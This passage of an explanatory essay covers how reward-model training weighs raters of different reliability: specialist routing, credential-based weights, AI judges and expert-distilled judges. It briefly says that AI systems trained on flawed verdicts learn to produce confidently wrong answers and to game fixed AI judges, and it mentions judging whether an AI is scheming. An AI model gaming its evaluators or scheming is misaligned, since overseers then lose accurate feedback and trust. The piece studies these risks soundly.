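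Random mistakes do much less damage. If the 90 other raters had guessed, 54% of the choices would have favoured the right answer, and the trained AI would have given that answer 83% of the time.

Reward models also generalize across questions, so if lay raters reward fluency in chemistry, the AI may learn to be fluent instead of correct in other subjects too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in reward model training data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies.

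Choosing which raters to exclude as unreliable can decide many of the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out raters who answered inconsistently, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters aren't necessarily accurate, so a filter like this would keep the doctors, who make the same mistake every time, and might drop a lay rater who guesses.

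### Choosing whom to ask

Instead of correcting for mixed labels afterwards, a developer can decide which rater should see each question. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, treat this as part of the learning problem. In their model, a rater prefers item i to item j with probability

exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))),

where U is an item's true value and β measures the rater's reliability. A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better item. Each rater also has a price. At every step, the system can either act on what it has learned so far or pay a rater to compare two items, and it plans ahead to see which is worth more. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) had studied a simpler version, in which the developer knows each rater's reliability from the start.

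In a simulated task of recommending research papers, the method did better than both methods that asked for advice only during a fixed opening period and a version that could not choose which rater to ask. The problems were small enough for the system to calculate its beliefs exactly, which would be impossible with a large language model.

The formula also implies that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 unit in one pair and by 3 units in another. A rater with β = 50 picks the better answer practically every time in both pairs, which shows which answer is better but not by how much. A rater with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second. Many verdicts from this rater would therefore show that the second difference is larger.

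But this holds only if people make mistakes in the way the formula describes, mostly when two items are close in value. Freedman and colleagues do not allow β to be negative, so every rater in their model is at least as likely to prefer the better item as the worse one. A system that learned from the doctors would therefore have to conclude that 2-methyl-2-butene was the better answer. Some newer methods in the statistical review let a rater's reliability vary with the type of question, or choose the question and the rater together. These could help the system learn that a doctor judges symptoms well but reactions poorly.

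A simpler approach is to ask cheap lay raters first and send the cases they are unsure about to specialists. Suppose lay raters judge 1,000 answers. They are right on 480 of the 600 they are confident about and 220 of the 400 they are unsure about. Specialists are right 90% of the time.

| Which answers specialists judge | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| 400 chosen at random | 780 |
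| The 400 that lay raters are unsure about | 840 |
| All | 900 |

Routing by confidence gives 70% of the possible improvement using 40% of the specialists' time. But the specialists never see the 120 answers that the lay raters judged confidently and wrongly. An AI trained on these verdicts would be rewarded for producing more such answers, and the share of cases reaching the specialists might fall as the verdicts got worse. Also sending specialists a random sample of the confident cases would give the developer a chance to notice this problem.

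Specialists must also be right where the first raters are wrong, and AI judges serving as specialists often aren't. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of written reasons, with more expensive language models as the second judge. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money but added little accuracy, beating the best single judge by at most 2.7 points even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which cases to pass on. A human specialist should help more, since their mistakes are less likely to match an AI's.

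### What does expertise cost?

Carro and colleagues paid the people who judged a debate alone an average of £16.93 an hour. At that rate, the 70 independent novices needed to match one expert would cost about £1,185 for every hour of the expert's time, if everyone worked at the same speed. Few experts charge that much, so a crowd of weak judges usually costs more than an expert. If their errors were independent, three near-experts who are each right 70% of the time would reach 78.4% accuracy by majority vote, and five would reach 83.7%, so they could be cheaper than an expert. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) suggests using the error rates from the Dawid–Skene method to work out each worker's full cost, because correcting a low-paid worker's mistakes can be expensive.

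Even a well-funded project can run short of expert review, because some subjects have only a handful of specialists and an AI can produce answers far faster than they can read them. One option is to use the experts' time to build an automated judge. Forum AI, a company that makes such judges and so has an interest in the result, describes its method in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. In several hundred hours of interviews, senior specialists explained how they assessed particular AI responses. Staff turned the specialists' reasoning into written standards, other experts used these to label a set of examples, and engineers adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels.

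The company tested this on the sources that AI models cite when answering questions about the news. The resulting judge's agreement with the experts on spotting bad sources was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI agents that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. The gap partly reflects different definitions, because the agents never saw the experts' categories or labels and invented their own five-point scales. The expert-guided judge did less well at rating the sourcing of whole responses, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts'.

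Every new subject needs new experts and new standards, so the judge produces a saving only when it assesses many answers. Each time it is used, it also repeats any mistakes its experts share. Forum AI tested it on finished responses, not on an AI being trained to get favorable verdicts from it, which is the situation where fixed AI judges have done worst.

### When should credentials count?

Job titles and degrees are attractive as weights because they are easy to check and do not require an answer key. They are also a rough guide to accuracy, as the studies of radiologists found. A developer can combine credentials with test scores by using the credential as a starting estimate. Suppose a specialist's qualification counts as eight correct answers out of ten. If the specialist then gets 22 out of 40 test questions right, the combined record is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the weight falls from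 1.39 to 0.41. The credential dominates when there are few test questions, but its influence shrinks as more are added until it hardly matters. Berend and Kontorovich show that Bayesian weights of this kind are the best possible if the starting estimates are sound.

The starting estimate of an expert's reliability should be lower in some fields than in others. Forum AI cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable where events follow regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Without these conditions, as in long-range political forecasting, expert judgment tends to be unreliable. A chemist quickly learns whether a reaction gave the expected product, but someone who assesses whether an advanced AI is scheming may never learn whether they were right, so years of experience should count for less in that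 work.

Choosing overseers by their credentials can also make shared mistakes worse. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time but learned the same mistakes are no better than one, and their unanimous verdicts look more trustworthy than they are. Adding an outsider who is right 65% of the time would not change any of these verdicts, since the outsider's weight is only 0.62. But the developer could still use the outsider's objections to choose which cases to re-examine, and would lose them by excluding everyone without the right degree.

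When equally qualified experts disagree, their weights cancel. If a second 80% expert joined the original panel and the two experts split, the four novices would decide the verdict. If the novices split three to one, the majority's answer would be only 60% likely to be right. It would be better to record that probability, or look for more evidence, than to give the AI a firm label. Forum AI instead takes such disagreements to a larger group of experts and settles them by majority vote if necessary. It acknowledges that expert consensus is not the same as objective truth and that another panel might have set different standards, and it plans to mark ambiguous cases as ambiguous.

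Whether experts should have the last word also depends on what their verdicts are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence about facts, and raters who have the authority to decide how an AI should behave. Expertise is a good reason to choose someone as a source of evidence. A chemist's vote should count for more on what a reaction produces, but not on whether an AI should help the public carry it out.
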